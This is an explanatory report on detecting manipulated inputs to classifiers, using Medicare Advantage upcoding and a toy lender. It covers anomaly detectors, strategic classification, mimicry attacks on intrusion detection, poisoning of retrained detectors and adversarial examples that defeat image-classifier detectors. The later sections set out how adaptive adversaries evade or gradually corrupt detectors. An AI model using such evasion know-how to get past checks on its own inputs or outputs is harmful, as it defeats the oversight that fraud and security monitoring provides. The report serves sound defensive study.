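# Detecting manipulated inputs to classifiers: anomaly detection and strategic classification

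## Manipulated inputs and two ways to look for them

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to a category using a description of it. A bank's classifier, for example, might sort loan applications into "accept" and "reject". Each item in the description is a feature, such as the applicant's income, debts or length of credit history. Many classifiers combine the features into a single score and compare it with a decision threshold. A bank using such a classifier would accept every application that scores at or above the threshold. Developers usually fit classifiers to past cases with known outcomes and rely on new cases resembling the old ones.

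The resemblance can break down when the people being judged know something about the rule. An agent is a person or organisation whose input the classifier judges and who may change that input. Manipulation is any change an agent makes to an input to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it as a feature. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy hundreds that nobody will read. Hardt and colleagues point out that hiding the rule offers limited protection, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions.

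### Gaming, misreporting and genuine change

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from an applicant's salary, savings and debts. One applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative, leaves it in a savings account until the lender has checked the balance, and then gives it back. The balance was accurate when the lender saw it, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. This is called gaming, which means manipulating an input to get a better decision without improving the outcome the classifier is meant to predict.

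A second applicant earns $40,000 but writes $60,000 on the form. This is misreporting, the kind of gaming in which the reported feature is false and the underlying fact stays the same. A third applicant pays off a credit card. This is a genuine change because the underlying fact changes, even if the applicant did it only to get the loan. Lower debts leave more money for repayments, so a lender has good reason to encourage it.

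Gaming and genuine change can overlap. The relative's $5,000 really did raise the savings balance for a while, and the unread books are in the house. Misreporting does not change the fact being reported, so outside evidence about that fact can expose the false report.

Researchers use these words differently. Hardt and colleagues reserve "gaming" for conduct that breaks no rules. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) apply the term to illegal reporting by health insurers. In *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) mainly distinguish false reports from real changes. The broad definition of gaming above covers both legal and illegal gaming.

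### How diagnoses become payments in US Medicare

Chang and colleagues studied insurers that work for Medicare, the US public health insurance system mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed amount per enrollee to cover their care. About 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, had chosen a private plan by 2025.

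The fixed amount has to reflect how ill each enrollee is, or insurers would avoid sick people. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, sets out the calculation in its March report. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the payment is a base rate multiplied by a risk score, and the steps are these:

1. Over the course of a year, the insurer sends the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the diagnoses recorded for each enrollee.
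2. CMS groups certain diagnoses into condition categories. Each category carries a weight, which reflects how much the condition adds to spending in traditional Medicare.
3. CMS adds those weights to an amount for age, sex and similar characteristics. The result is the risk score, where 1.0 stands for the average person in traditional Medicare.
4. CMS cuts every private plan's risk scores by 5.9 percent, because it knows that private plans record more diagnoses.
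5. In the following year CMS multiplies the score by the plan's base rate, which depends on the plan's own bid and on a spending benchmark for the county. Diagnoses from 2025 therefore set payments for 2026.

MedPAC illustrates the incentive with an 80-year-old man in 2022. His age and sex brought the insurer $6,726 a year and his uncomplicated diabetes $1,284, a total of $8,010. If the insurer also reported vascular disease, the payment rose by $3,620, or 45 percent, to $11,630, whether or not anyone treated the condition.

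The output here is a sum of money instead of a yes or no, but the structure matches the loan case. The insurer is the agent, the diagnoses are the features, and the insurer can raise its payment by reporting extraneous diagnoses, a practice usually called "upcoding."

Insurers pay staff to search medical charts for conditions that a doctor noted but never coded, and they arrange health assessments that turn up more. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in these two ways brought plans about $34 billion in 2023. Some of these diagnoses are certainly correct, but the payment can still be too high because the weights come from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little financial reason to record every illness. A plan that codes more thoroughly therefore receives more than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same person. Adding true codes to collect that difference is gaming,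 but it is not misreporting, as inventing a condition would be. An insurer can also cause genuine change by reaching high-risk people early and improving their health, as Zapzalka and colleagues note.

### What the extra diagnoses cost

MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14 percent) more on private-plan enrollees in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion of this to favorable selection, the tendency of people who cost less than their risk scores predict to join private plans. Heavier coding accounts for another $22 billion, and a remaining component lowers the total by about $3 billion. The coding figure comes from risk scores that are about 10 percent higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare. After the 5.9 percent cut, the scores are still roughly 4 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035).

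The $22 billion is an estimate of extra coding from all causes, and MedPAC says that the available data often cannot separate fraud from thorough record-keeping. MedPAC compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and assumes that any remaining gap in risk scores comes from coding. In a June presentation, MedPAC (2026) lists this assumption among the method's limitations, since private-plan enrollees might be sicker. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Differences between the populations that agents serve also affect the reported features, and an analyst can mistake those effects for gaming.

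Some evidence suggests that confounding does not explain most of the gap. A 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, used laboratory data and medical records and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were not more common among private-plan enrollees. But in the data that determine payment, Kronick and colleagues found that private plans reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare did, and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often. Diabetes is a partial exception, because Oseran and colleagues did find more of it among private-plan enrollees.

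CMS staff have published a lower estimate of the excess that remains after the cut, between 1.5 and 2 percent, but it is for 2022, while MedPAC's 4 percent is for 2026. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the pro-industry Better Medicare Alliance, cites the CMS estimate as grounds for doubting MedPAC's numbers. According to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), CMS staff estimated what the excess would have been in 2022 under the current version of the payment model, which drops or limits many of the diagnoses that private plans reported most heavily. Extra coding tends to grow over time, and MedPAC's latest measured growth, under the older model, was 0.7 percentage points a year. Four years at that pace would raise the CMS figure to slightly above 4 percent.

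Revised estimates add to the confusion. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* (2026) reports a fall in total excess spending from $84 billion in 2025 to $76 billion in 2026, but the $84 billion was an earlier projection. MedPAC now estimates $76 billion for 2025 as well, mainly because the first actual data under the new payment model showed less extra coding than it had expected. KFF gives $28 billion as the coding component for 2026, which is MedPAC's figure for 2025.

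Figures in the research literature on detection look even harder to reconcile. Chang and colleagues cite a cost of over $12 billion a year for upcoding, and Zapzalka and colleagues cite $50 billion in overpayments without stating a period. Both figures come from other work. Estimates differ greatly by year alone. MedPAC's own series for coding goes from $13 billion in 2020 to $38 billion in 2023 and back down to $22 billion in 2026. No year in that series reaches $50 billion, so the figure Zapzalka and colleagues cite probably covers several years or a broader set of payments. Estimates also vary in whether they count only false diagnoses or all additional ones, and whether they subtract the 5.9 percent cut.

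### Unusual inputs and profitable inputs

Anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A detector compares each input with reference data and typically gives it an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from normal. This doesn't require knowing who might be cheating or why. Some false diagnoses stand out in this way. Federal auditors examined cases in which an acute stroke appeared on a single doctor's record and on no hospital record, which is odd for an emergency. MedPAC reports that 96 percent of those stroke codes were wrong, and that most of the patients should have had a "history of stroke" code, which adds nothing to the payment.

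The 80-year-old with diabetes and vascular disease is a harder case. Many men his age have both conditions, so a false report of vascular disease produces an ordinary record. Chang and colleagues point out that manipulated inputs may not be outliers when gaming is common in the data or when each agent makes only small changes. Both situations are plausible in Medicare. If many insurers add the same code, the detector will treat it as normal.

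Strategic classification uses an agent's incentives to predict which input the agent would submit. The manipulation cost is the money, effort or risk involved in moving an input from one value to another, and the agent's best response is the input with the highest gain after subtracting that cost. For the vascular disease code, the gain is $3,620 a year. The cost includes the staff time to search the chart and, if the code is false, the chance of a penalty. An insurer that expects those costs to be below $3,620 has a reason to add the code, even if the resulting record looks ordinary.

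The same reasoning helps anticipate how agents will react to a new rule. From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a specific medical visit, and it expects this to lower average payments by 1.5 percent. KFF warns that the saving could be smaller if insurers put more effort into linking their reviews to visits. Last year's records alone could not supply that forecast, which comes from thinking about what insurers want.

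Its weakness is that it requires knowing or assuming the gains and costs. In Medicare, the gain is easy to find because the payment formula is public, but the cost is harder to determine. Chang and colleagues observe that penalties for upcoding are too rare to show what fraud costs an insurer, and that costs may differ between for-profit and non-profit companies. Anomaly detection doesn't need the gains or costs, but it assumes that manipulated inputs look different from honest ones.

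### Flags, rankings and rates

Detectors also differ in their output. Some flag individual inputs as suspect, such as a stroke code on a particular record. Some rank agents by their apparent willingness to manipulate inputs, as Chang and colleagues do for insurers. Others estimate the rate of manipulation in a population of inputs. Zapzalka and colleagues, for example, estimate the share of an insurer's reported diagnoses that are false.

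Suppose two insurers each report diabetes for 1,000 enrollees, and 5 percent of the first insurer's reports are false, compared with 20 percent of the second's. A correct ranking by this rate puts the second insurer first for an audit. But if the false reports have the same features as the true ones, no method that uses only those features can flag which 200 of the second insurer's reports are false. An analyst might still estimate the rate from later outcomes, such as how many of the 1,000 enrollees go on to need diabetes care.

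The most useful output depends on the decision it supports. To reclaim money for a specific diagnosis, Medicare needs evidence about that diagnosis. To correct payments overall, a rate may be enough, which is roughly how the 5.9 percent cut works. But a single rate treats all agents alike. In 2024, coding among the ten largest private insurers ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare's level to about 20 percent above it. The uniform cut therefore took money from insurers that had coded lightly and left the heaviest coders with much of their gain.

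### A lender with one score

Medicare is too complex for exact calculation, so this report also uses a much simpler example. A lender sees one number for each applicant, a credit score. Half of all applicants are qualified, meaning they would repay, and their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, written N(1,1). The other half are unqualified, and their scores follow N(−1,1). The lender accepts every applicant with a score of 0 or more.

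When applicants report honestly, the lender makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects a qualified applicant whose score falls below 0, one standard deviation below the qualified average, and it approves an unqualified applicant whose score reaches 0, one standard deviation above the unqualified average. Each mistake affects 15.9 percent of the applicants in its group, so the overall error rate is also 15.9 percent. Out of 1,000 applicants, the lender turns away about 79 of the 500 who would have repaid and lends to about 79 of the 500 who will not.

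No other threshold does better under these conditions. The two curves cross at 0, so a score above 0 is more likely to belong to a qualified applicant and a score below 0 to an unqualified one. This holds only if applicants submit their true scores. An unqualified applicant at −0.2 can get the loan by raising the submitted score slightly.

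## How outlier and novelty detectors work, and what they assume

A lender who suspects that applicants are raising their scores could start by looking for odd applications. An anomaly detector automates that search. It scores each application against reference data and flags those that score above a cutoff the lender chooses.

The reference data are often the same applications the lender is checking. The lender doesn't know which of them are honest but expects most to be, so the manipulated ones should stand out. Alternatively, the lender can use a novelty detector, which is an anomaly detector trained only on data believed to be free of manipulation. Applications from before the lender began using the classifier might work, because nobody yet had a reason to change them. Zapzalka and colleagues treat claims from traditional Medicare as clean for a similar reason. But even clean data can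 differ from the honest records being checked. Doctors in traditional Medicare leave some true diagnoses uncoded, so an accurate and thorough record from a private plan may look unusual by comparison.

### Distances

A nearest-neighbour detector starts with the features of a new application and of every reference application. It usually rescales them first, so that income in dollars does not swamp age in years. It then measures the distance from the new application to each reference application, sorts the distances and returns the k-th smallest:

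score(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest reference record

With k = 5, an applicant's score rises with the distance to their fifth-nearest neighbour, so an applicant with at least five close neighbours gets a low score. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that averages the squared distances to all k neighbours.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the centre of the data, after allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features move together. The inputs are the record's features x, the reference average μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, a table of the features' variances and covariances:

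D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the record and the average. With several features, D is also large for unusual combinations of values. Suppose salaries and savings both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.05. An applicant whose salary is one standard deviation below average and whose savings are one above has a distance of 3.16, even though neither value is unusual by itself. Someone on a low salary who borrows money to inflate a savings balance could have this profile.

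### Random cuts and tail probabilities

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the rest. To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of reference records, typically 256. It picks a feature at random, picks a random cutting point between the sample's lowest and highest values, and divides the records in two. It repeats this on each part until every record stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A typical forest has 100 trees. The detector then sends the new record down each tree and counts the cuts it passes:

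score(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

Here h(x) is the number of cuts needed to isolate x, averaged over all the trees, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 records. A record that takes an average of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5. An applicant with an enormous income might take only 3, which gives a score of 0.82.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, proposed a detector that uses the tails of each feature's distribution and has no settings to tune. For a new record, it works as follows:

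1. For each feature j, the detector finds the share of reference records with a value at or below the new one (the left tail, Lⱼ) and the share at or above it (the right tail, Rⱼ).
2. It takes the negative logarithm of each share, so that rare values produce large numbers. If only 1 percent of applicants earn as much as this one, the right tail for income contributes −ln(0.01) = 4.61.
3. It adds these numbers across features in three ways: using only left tails, using only right tails, and using whichever tail is longer for each feature, judged by the skewness of the data.
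4. The final score is the largest of the three sums:

score(x) = max(−Σⱼ ln Lⱼ, −Σⱼ ln Rⱼ, −Σⱼ ln Tⱼ), where Tⱼ is the tail chosen by skewness

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the tail probabilities, which gives the correct joint probability only if the features are independent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. In the salary example, the applicant who is above average on both features gets an ECOD score of 3.68. The low earner with high savings never scores higher than that, whichever way the data are skewed, because ECOD examines each feature separately and so misses the combination that produced a large Mahalanobis distance.

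### Boundaries and reconstructions

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the reference data. Training selects the records that define the boundary and gives each one a weight. With the most common version, the score of a new record is:

score(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The xᵢ are reference records and the αᵢ are their weights, which are zero for records well inside the boundary. Each weighted record subtracts more from the score the closer it is to x, and γ controls how quickly this effect fades with distance. A new record far from all the weighted ones therefore gets a high score. The constant ρ places the boundary at a score of zero. The user also sets ν, which caps the share of reference records outside the boundary.

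An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. Training adjusts the network to rebuild the reference data as accurately as possible. The anomaly score is the error that remains:

score(x) = ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt record

The compression forces the network to rely on regularities in the reference data, such as the link between salary and savings. When a record breaks these regularities, the network tends to reconstruct it inaccurately. Autoencoders can also take sequences as input. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), which also surveys uses in industry, reports that IBM Research France is developing an autoencoder that encodes series of financial transactions to look for fraud.

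### The sparse-region assumption

All six scores tend to rise as a record moves away from the bulk of the reference data. Li and colleagues give the usual justification that outliers are rare events and rare events occur where the data are sparse. To use such a score against manipulation, the lender must also assume that manipulated inputs lie where the reference data are sparse.

This can fail for the lender with one credit score. Suppose applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 1 unit. The lender accepts everyone at 0 or above, so they have no reason to go past 0, and every applicant with a true score between −1 and 0 submits exactly 0. The density of honest scores, meaning how thickly they are packed around a given value, is 0.2265 at −1 and 0.2420 at 0, where it is highest, so manipulation moves each of these applicants to the most typical score in the population.

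The table below compares three scores under three of the detectors, using 1,000 honest applicants as reference data. The nearest-neighbour distances are approximate.

| Submitted score | Density | Distance to 5th neighbour | ECOD score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true score of a manipulator) | 0.2265 | 0.011 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| 0 (the same person after manipulation) | 0.2420 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0 |
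| 3 (an honest, very strong applicant) | 0.0271 | 0.092 | 4.47 | 2.12 |

Every detector rates the applicant as more normal after cheating than before. The ECOD and Mahalanobis scores at 0 are the lowest those methods can give here. The applicant most likely to be flagged is an honest one with an excellent record. Changing the cutoff doesn't help, because any cutoff low enough to flag a score of 0 would flag everyone else too.

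Li and colleagues write that an outlier is unlikely to resemble normal points in all dimensions. That is reasonable for a broken sensor or a typing error, which doesn't favor any particular values, but less so for a person who chooses the input and wants it to look ordinary. In a simulation of false employment claims on loan applications, Zapzalka and colleagues found that a one-class support vector machine failed because the false reports remained plausible.

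Even without a manipulator, detectors perform poorly when anomalies sit among normal records. Li and colleagues tested 12 detectors on 30 public datasets and measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal record. Guessing yields an AUROC of 0.5. On the Speech dataset, where the anomalies lay in the middle of the normal points, 11 of the 12 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5.

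Additional features can make anomalies harder to hide. On another dataset, Ionosphere, the anomalies were not in the tails of any single feature, and ECOD reached an AUROC of 0.83. The nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.93, probably because it compares whole combinations of features. The lender could similarly benefit from collecting salary as well as savings, since an applicant who inflates only one breaks the usual relationship between the two. But the applicant might then adjust both, or inflate savings only to a level that is believable for their salary.

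### When manipulation is common

If the reference data contain manipulated records, a detector can learn to treat manipulation as normal and miss even crude cheating. Suppose some applicants submit a score of 6. Honest applicants' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so 6 is 4.24 standard deviations above the average. If the reference data contained only honest applicants, a lender using the common "three-sigma" rule, which flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average, would catch everyone who submitted a 6.

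Now suppose the lender computes the average and standard deviation from all submitted scores. If 1 percent of applicants submit a 6, the false scores lie 3.89 standard deviations from the new average, and the rule still works. If 5 percent do it, the distance falls to exactly 3. At 10 percent, the average rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 2.24, so the distance is only 2.41 and the rule catches none of the false scores. Each false score makes the others look more normal, even if no applicant knows anything about the detector.

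With more robust statistics, the problem appears only when there are more outliers. Li and colleagues mention a version of the rule based on quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. It flags any value that falls below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the gap between them. With 10 percent of applicants at 6, the upper limit is about 5.0 and the lender still catches them, but with 20 percent the limit rises to about 6.6 and the lender misses them all.

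Nearest-neighbour detectors can fail much sooner when false records resemble one another. Ten identical false applications among 1,000 are enough to defeat a detector with k = 5, because each has nine others at a distance of zero. Setting k to 20 would expose them, since each one's 20 nearest neighbours would include records outside the group. But k has to exceed the number of copies, which the lender doesn't know.

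A fixed percentile cutoff also limits how much fraud a detector can catch. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) describes a system that flags transactions whose autoencoder error exceeds the 99th percentile, or the top 1 percent. Such a cutoff flags roughly the same number of transactions whether or not any are fraudulent. If 10 percent were fraudulent, it could catch at most a tenth of them, however good the scores were.

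A novelty detector avoids contamination if its reference data are clean. It would keep flagging the scores of 6 no matter how many people submitted them, but it would still miss the applicants who move to 0, because that score is typical of honest applicants too. Its reference data also go out of date. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) notes that new products, harvest seasons and public holidays all change how honest customers use their accounts. A detector trained on last year's customers may flag this year's for changes unrelated to cheating.

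### When manipulation is rare

Rare manipulation keeps the reference data fairly clean, but false alarms then take over. Suppose that applicants manipulated 1 percent of 10,000 applications. A detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 manipulated applications, but also 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15 percent. In general:

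share of flags that are correct = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of inputs that are manipulated, r is the share of manipulated inputs that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest inputs that it wrongly flags. In this example, f would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

Real rates can be even lower. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* puts fraud at under 1 percent of credit card transactions. Nahimana and Gaba used a synthetic dataset of 9.5 million transactions in which about 0.1 percent were money laundering, a rate they consider realistic. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of the flags from the detector above would be correct. Nahimana and Gaba also cite reports that more than 90 to 95 percent of alerts from conventional rule-based monitoring are false.

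Investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, so Nahimana and Gaba tuned their system to make about 90 percent of them correct. They first trained a supervised model, which learns from past transactions already marked as laundering or legitimate. On the most recent 1.43 million transactions, it raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, about 1,400 of those transactions would have been laundering, so the model missed more than 95 percent of them. When they combined the model with anomaly scores, including those from an autoencoder, it raised 65 alerts, of which 59 were correct. The anomaly scores made the alerts slightly more reliable but found no additional laundering overall. Because the data were synthetic, the test left out launderers who change their methods in response to monitoring.

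### What detectors do catch

Anomaly detection is still useful because much fraud is crude and some of it is new. A supervised model needs past examples of a scheme, while an anomaly detector can flag one that nobody has labelled. Researchers usually test these detectors on datasets with known anomalies, using the labels only to evaluate the results.

Ding and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 14 detectors and 2,446 datasets. In 790 of the datasets, the anomalies were real events that the original tables marked with words such as "fraud," "failure" or "attack." The researchers trained each detector on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. They ranked the detectors on each dataset by how well they placed anomalies above normal records. On the 690 public datasets with real-event anomalies, OutFormer, a pretrained neural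 network that needs no fitting to new data, had the best average rank, 5.43. The one-class support vector machine averaged 6.42, the nearest-neighbour detector 6.76 and the isolation forest 8.43.

These ranks show which detectors did better than others, but not how much fraud they would catch. Ding and colleagues also kept only datasets in which a supervised model could separate anomalies from normal records at least moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.6 or more. This filter removes datasets whose labels are unrelated to the features, but it would also remove datasets in which the manipulation was very well hidden, so the results provide little evidence about how detectors perform on such datasets.

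*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports average AUROCs on 47 datasets from ADBench, an older collection: 0.762 for the isolation forest, 0.744 for ECOD, 0.730 for the one-class support vector machine and 0.729 for the nearest-neighbour detector. These are clearly better than guessing, but not good enough for rare fraud. If the scores of honest and manipulated records follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.762 that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest records catches about 26 percent of manipulated ones. If 1 percent of records were manipulated, about one flag in twenty would be correct. The hypothetical detector that caught 90 percent in the earlier calculation would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

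The ranking of detectors is not very stable either. In tests by Li and colleagues, ECOD came first with an average of 0.825, ahead of the isolation forest at 0.809. *FlexTab* (2026) concludes that essentially all detectors trained without labels are statistically equivalent on ADBench, but Ding and colleagues found significant differences with their much larger collection. They also argue that ADBench favours simple distance methods because its anomalies mostly resemble random noise spread across many features at once. Someone trying to look creditworthy has no reason to produce such noise.

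Evidence from a working institution is harder to find. *FRAUDGUESS* (Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos, 2025) analysed a dataset of card payments, on the scale of millions, from an unnamed financial institution. It reduced each card's history to four features: the number of transactions, the number of distinct amounts, the number of distinct time gaps between transactions, and the median amount. A person then looked at plots of pairs of features and marked the cards that lay far from the rest. For example, a card with many transactions but very few distinct time gaps suggests that a machine is making the payments.

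This turned up three patterns that the institution's experts had not known about, and the experts later judged two of them fraudulent or highly suspicious. One card had been used for 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 and about three minutes apart, and most went to the same small merchant. The institution had considered these payments honest until the researchers flagged them. Altogether, the method caught hundreds of fraudulent transactions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

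The approach worked partly because the researchers used known fraud cases to help choose the features, and because a person, not an automatic score, picked out the suspicious cards. Fraudulent cards of the same type also formed tight groups of tens in the plots. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 5 might have given these cards low anomaly scores, since each card's nearest neighbours could be other fraudulent cards.

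Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that fraudsters make many small charges because a single large one would attract attention. The small amounts hid the fraud from anyone watching for large payments, but the repetition in amounts and timing made it unusual. A fraudster who varied both would remove those signs.

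## What happens when inputs are shaped to pass the detector

A fraudster who varied the amounts and timing of the charges would be an adaptive adversary, someone who takes the detector into account when choosing the input. They need an input that gets the decision they want from the classifier and an anomaly score below the cutoff from the detector. The detector stops them only if no such input exists or if producing one would take more money or effort than they are willing to spend.

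The second test makes no difference for the lender with a single credit score, because applicants who raise their scores to 0 get the loan and look more ordinary than before.

A detector can limit manipulation more when it compares features. In the earlier example, applicants' salaries and savings have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose savings are at least one standard deviation above average. An applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both needs to inflate savings by two standard deviations. The lender then adds a Mahalanobis detector with a cutoff of 2.45, which flags 5 percent of honest applicants. The inflated application has a distance of 3.16, so the detector flags it, but the applicant can still pass by also overstating salary by 0.46 standard deviations. To force a salary overstatement about twice as large, 0.91 standard deviations, the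 lender would have to lower the cutoff to 1.79 and flag 20 percent of honest applicants. The detector makes manipulation harder without preventing it, and a stricter cutoff flags more honest applicants.

### Mimicry in intrusion detection

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies this problem in computer security. Intrusion detection systems monitor a computer for signs of a break-in, and some of them are anomaly detectors. The paper examines one called pH, which monitors a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on. During a period without attacks, pH records every run of six consecutive calls. Later it counts the runs that are not in its records, and a high count suggests an attack.

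Wagner and Soto used the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion that imitates normal behaviour closely enough to avoid an alarm. They trained the detector pH on two days of ordinary file downloads and confirmed that it detected a published attack on the file server. They then reasoned that an attacker can succeed unnoticed if the set of call sequences that pH accepts as normal overlaps with the set that achieves the attacker's aim.

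For the original attack they found no overlap, because three of its calls always produced an unfamiliar run. But a different series of steps could do similar harm, and their program found a way to carry out those steps with no unfamiliar runs. Testing pH only on the original attack would have suggested that it worked.

The evidence is narrow, as Wagner and Soto acknowledge. They tested one attack, one server program and one detector, and compared the sequence with records of normal behaviour without running it as a live attack. They advised designers to monitor the details of each call as well as its type, and to keep the record of normal behaviour small and precise. Both measures give an attacker fewer ways to avoid detection, but a narrower definition of normal also tends to cause more false alarms when legitimate behaviour changes.

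### Detectors that learn from what they accept

Operators often retrain their detectors on recent data because honest behaviour changes. If those data consist of inputs the detector accepted, an adversary can influence what it will accept next. For example, if a lender retrained every month on accepted applications, small exaggerations in one month could make larger ones look normal in the next.

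Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast this can happen. Their detector averages its reference data to find a centre and flags any input that lies more than a fixed radius away. The adversary wants it to accept a particular input outside that radius, and submits acceptable inputs that gradually pull the centre towards the target. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, i the number of inputs the adversary has submitted, and n the number of reference records at the start. The outcome depends on the detector's memory and on who supplies the new data:

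- If the detector keeps all past data, D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).
- If it keeps only n records and drops an old one for each new one, D = i/n for the most exposed versions.
- If it keeps only n records and the adversary supplies a share ν of the new inputs, the expected value of D never exceeds ν/(1 − ν).

The first two formulas assume that the adversary supplies all the new data. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 records and the target lies four radii from the centre, so the centre has to move three radii. The adversary needs about 19,000 inputs if the detector has unlimited memory, but only 3,000 if its memory is fixed. Unlimited memory is safer, but it makes the detector slow to adapt to changes in honest behaviour.

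Under the third formula, an adversary who supplies 5 percent of the inputs can move the centre by an average of only 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it three radii would require at least 75 percent of the inputs. The movement is limited because honest inputs keep pulling the centre back. The proof assumes that the average of the honest inputs does not change during the attack.

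The proof also assumes at first that the detector accepts every honest input. Kloft and Laskov then drop this assumption and suppose instead that the operator restores a safe version whenever the false alarm rate exceeds α. The limit becomes [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]. This is 0.063 radii when ν is 5 percent and α is 1 percent, so the protection remains strong.

In an experiment with recorded web traffic and 20 types of attack, Kloft and Laskov gave the adversary full control of the new data. The detector held 250 requests, and the adversary had to replace at most 35 percent of them before the detector accepted the attack. The detector's security therefore depends heavily on the share of data the adversary controls. In Medicare that share could be large, because a detector trained on private-plan records would get all its data from insurers that gain by adding codes.

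### Are manipulated images statistically different?

Much of the later research concerns image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, an altered photograph of a truck may look unchanged to a person but be labeled an airplane by the classifier.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from the classifier's training data, because the classifier would label them correctly if they came from the same distribution. But classifiers also make mistakes on honest inputs, which weakens this argument. A real difference between the two distributions might also be too small to detect without an enormous number of examples.

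Grosse and colleagues looked for the difference with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. They applied it to handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. In most cases, the test detected sets of 10 to 100 adversarial examples in all 200 repetitions. It did worst against an attack that changed about one pixel in each digit image, which it failed to detect even with 500 altered images.

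A two-sample test can't identify which inputs in a set are adversarial, and it loses power when the adversary mixes them with many unmanipulated ones. Grosse and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. On the digits, the retrained classifier flagged about 84 percent of the examples from an attack that changes a few pixels and over 99 percent from one that changes the whole image. It wrongly flagged about 0.5 percent of unmanipulated images. On the Android apps, one attack still succeeded, but it had to alter 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

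Their own tests already showed that detection depended on the attack. A classifier trained on the few-pixel attack also caught most of the whole-image examples, but one trained on the whole-image attack caught fewer than 10 percent of the few-pixel examples. They acknowledge in a footnote that newer attacks, which search harder for a suitable input, defeat the approach.

### Ten detectors re-examined

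*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Grosse and colleagues' methods. It considered three kinds of adversary: one who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its exact settings or training data.

The table below compares the first two. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Distortion is the average distance between the original and altered images, which was 2.05 on MNIST without any detector. Principal components are directions in which the data vary, ordered from most variation to least.

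| What the detector used | Unaware adversary | Aware adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded; distortion rose to 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always succeeded; distortion rose to 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Defeated it; distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
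| Activity in the minor principal components | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated it |
| Classification from the main principal components only | No separate test | Less robust than an ordinary image network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | Caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No test needed after this failure |
| Two-sample test on sets of images | Found no difference in 100 MNIST or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | No test needed after this failure |
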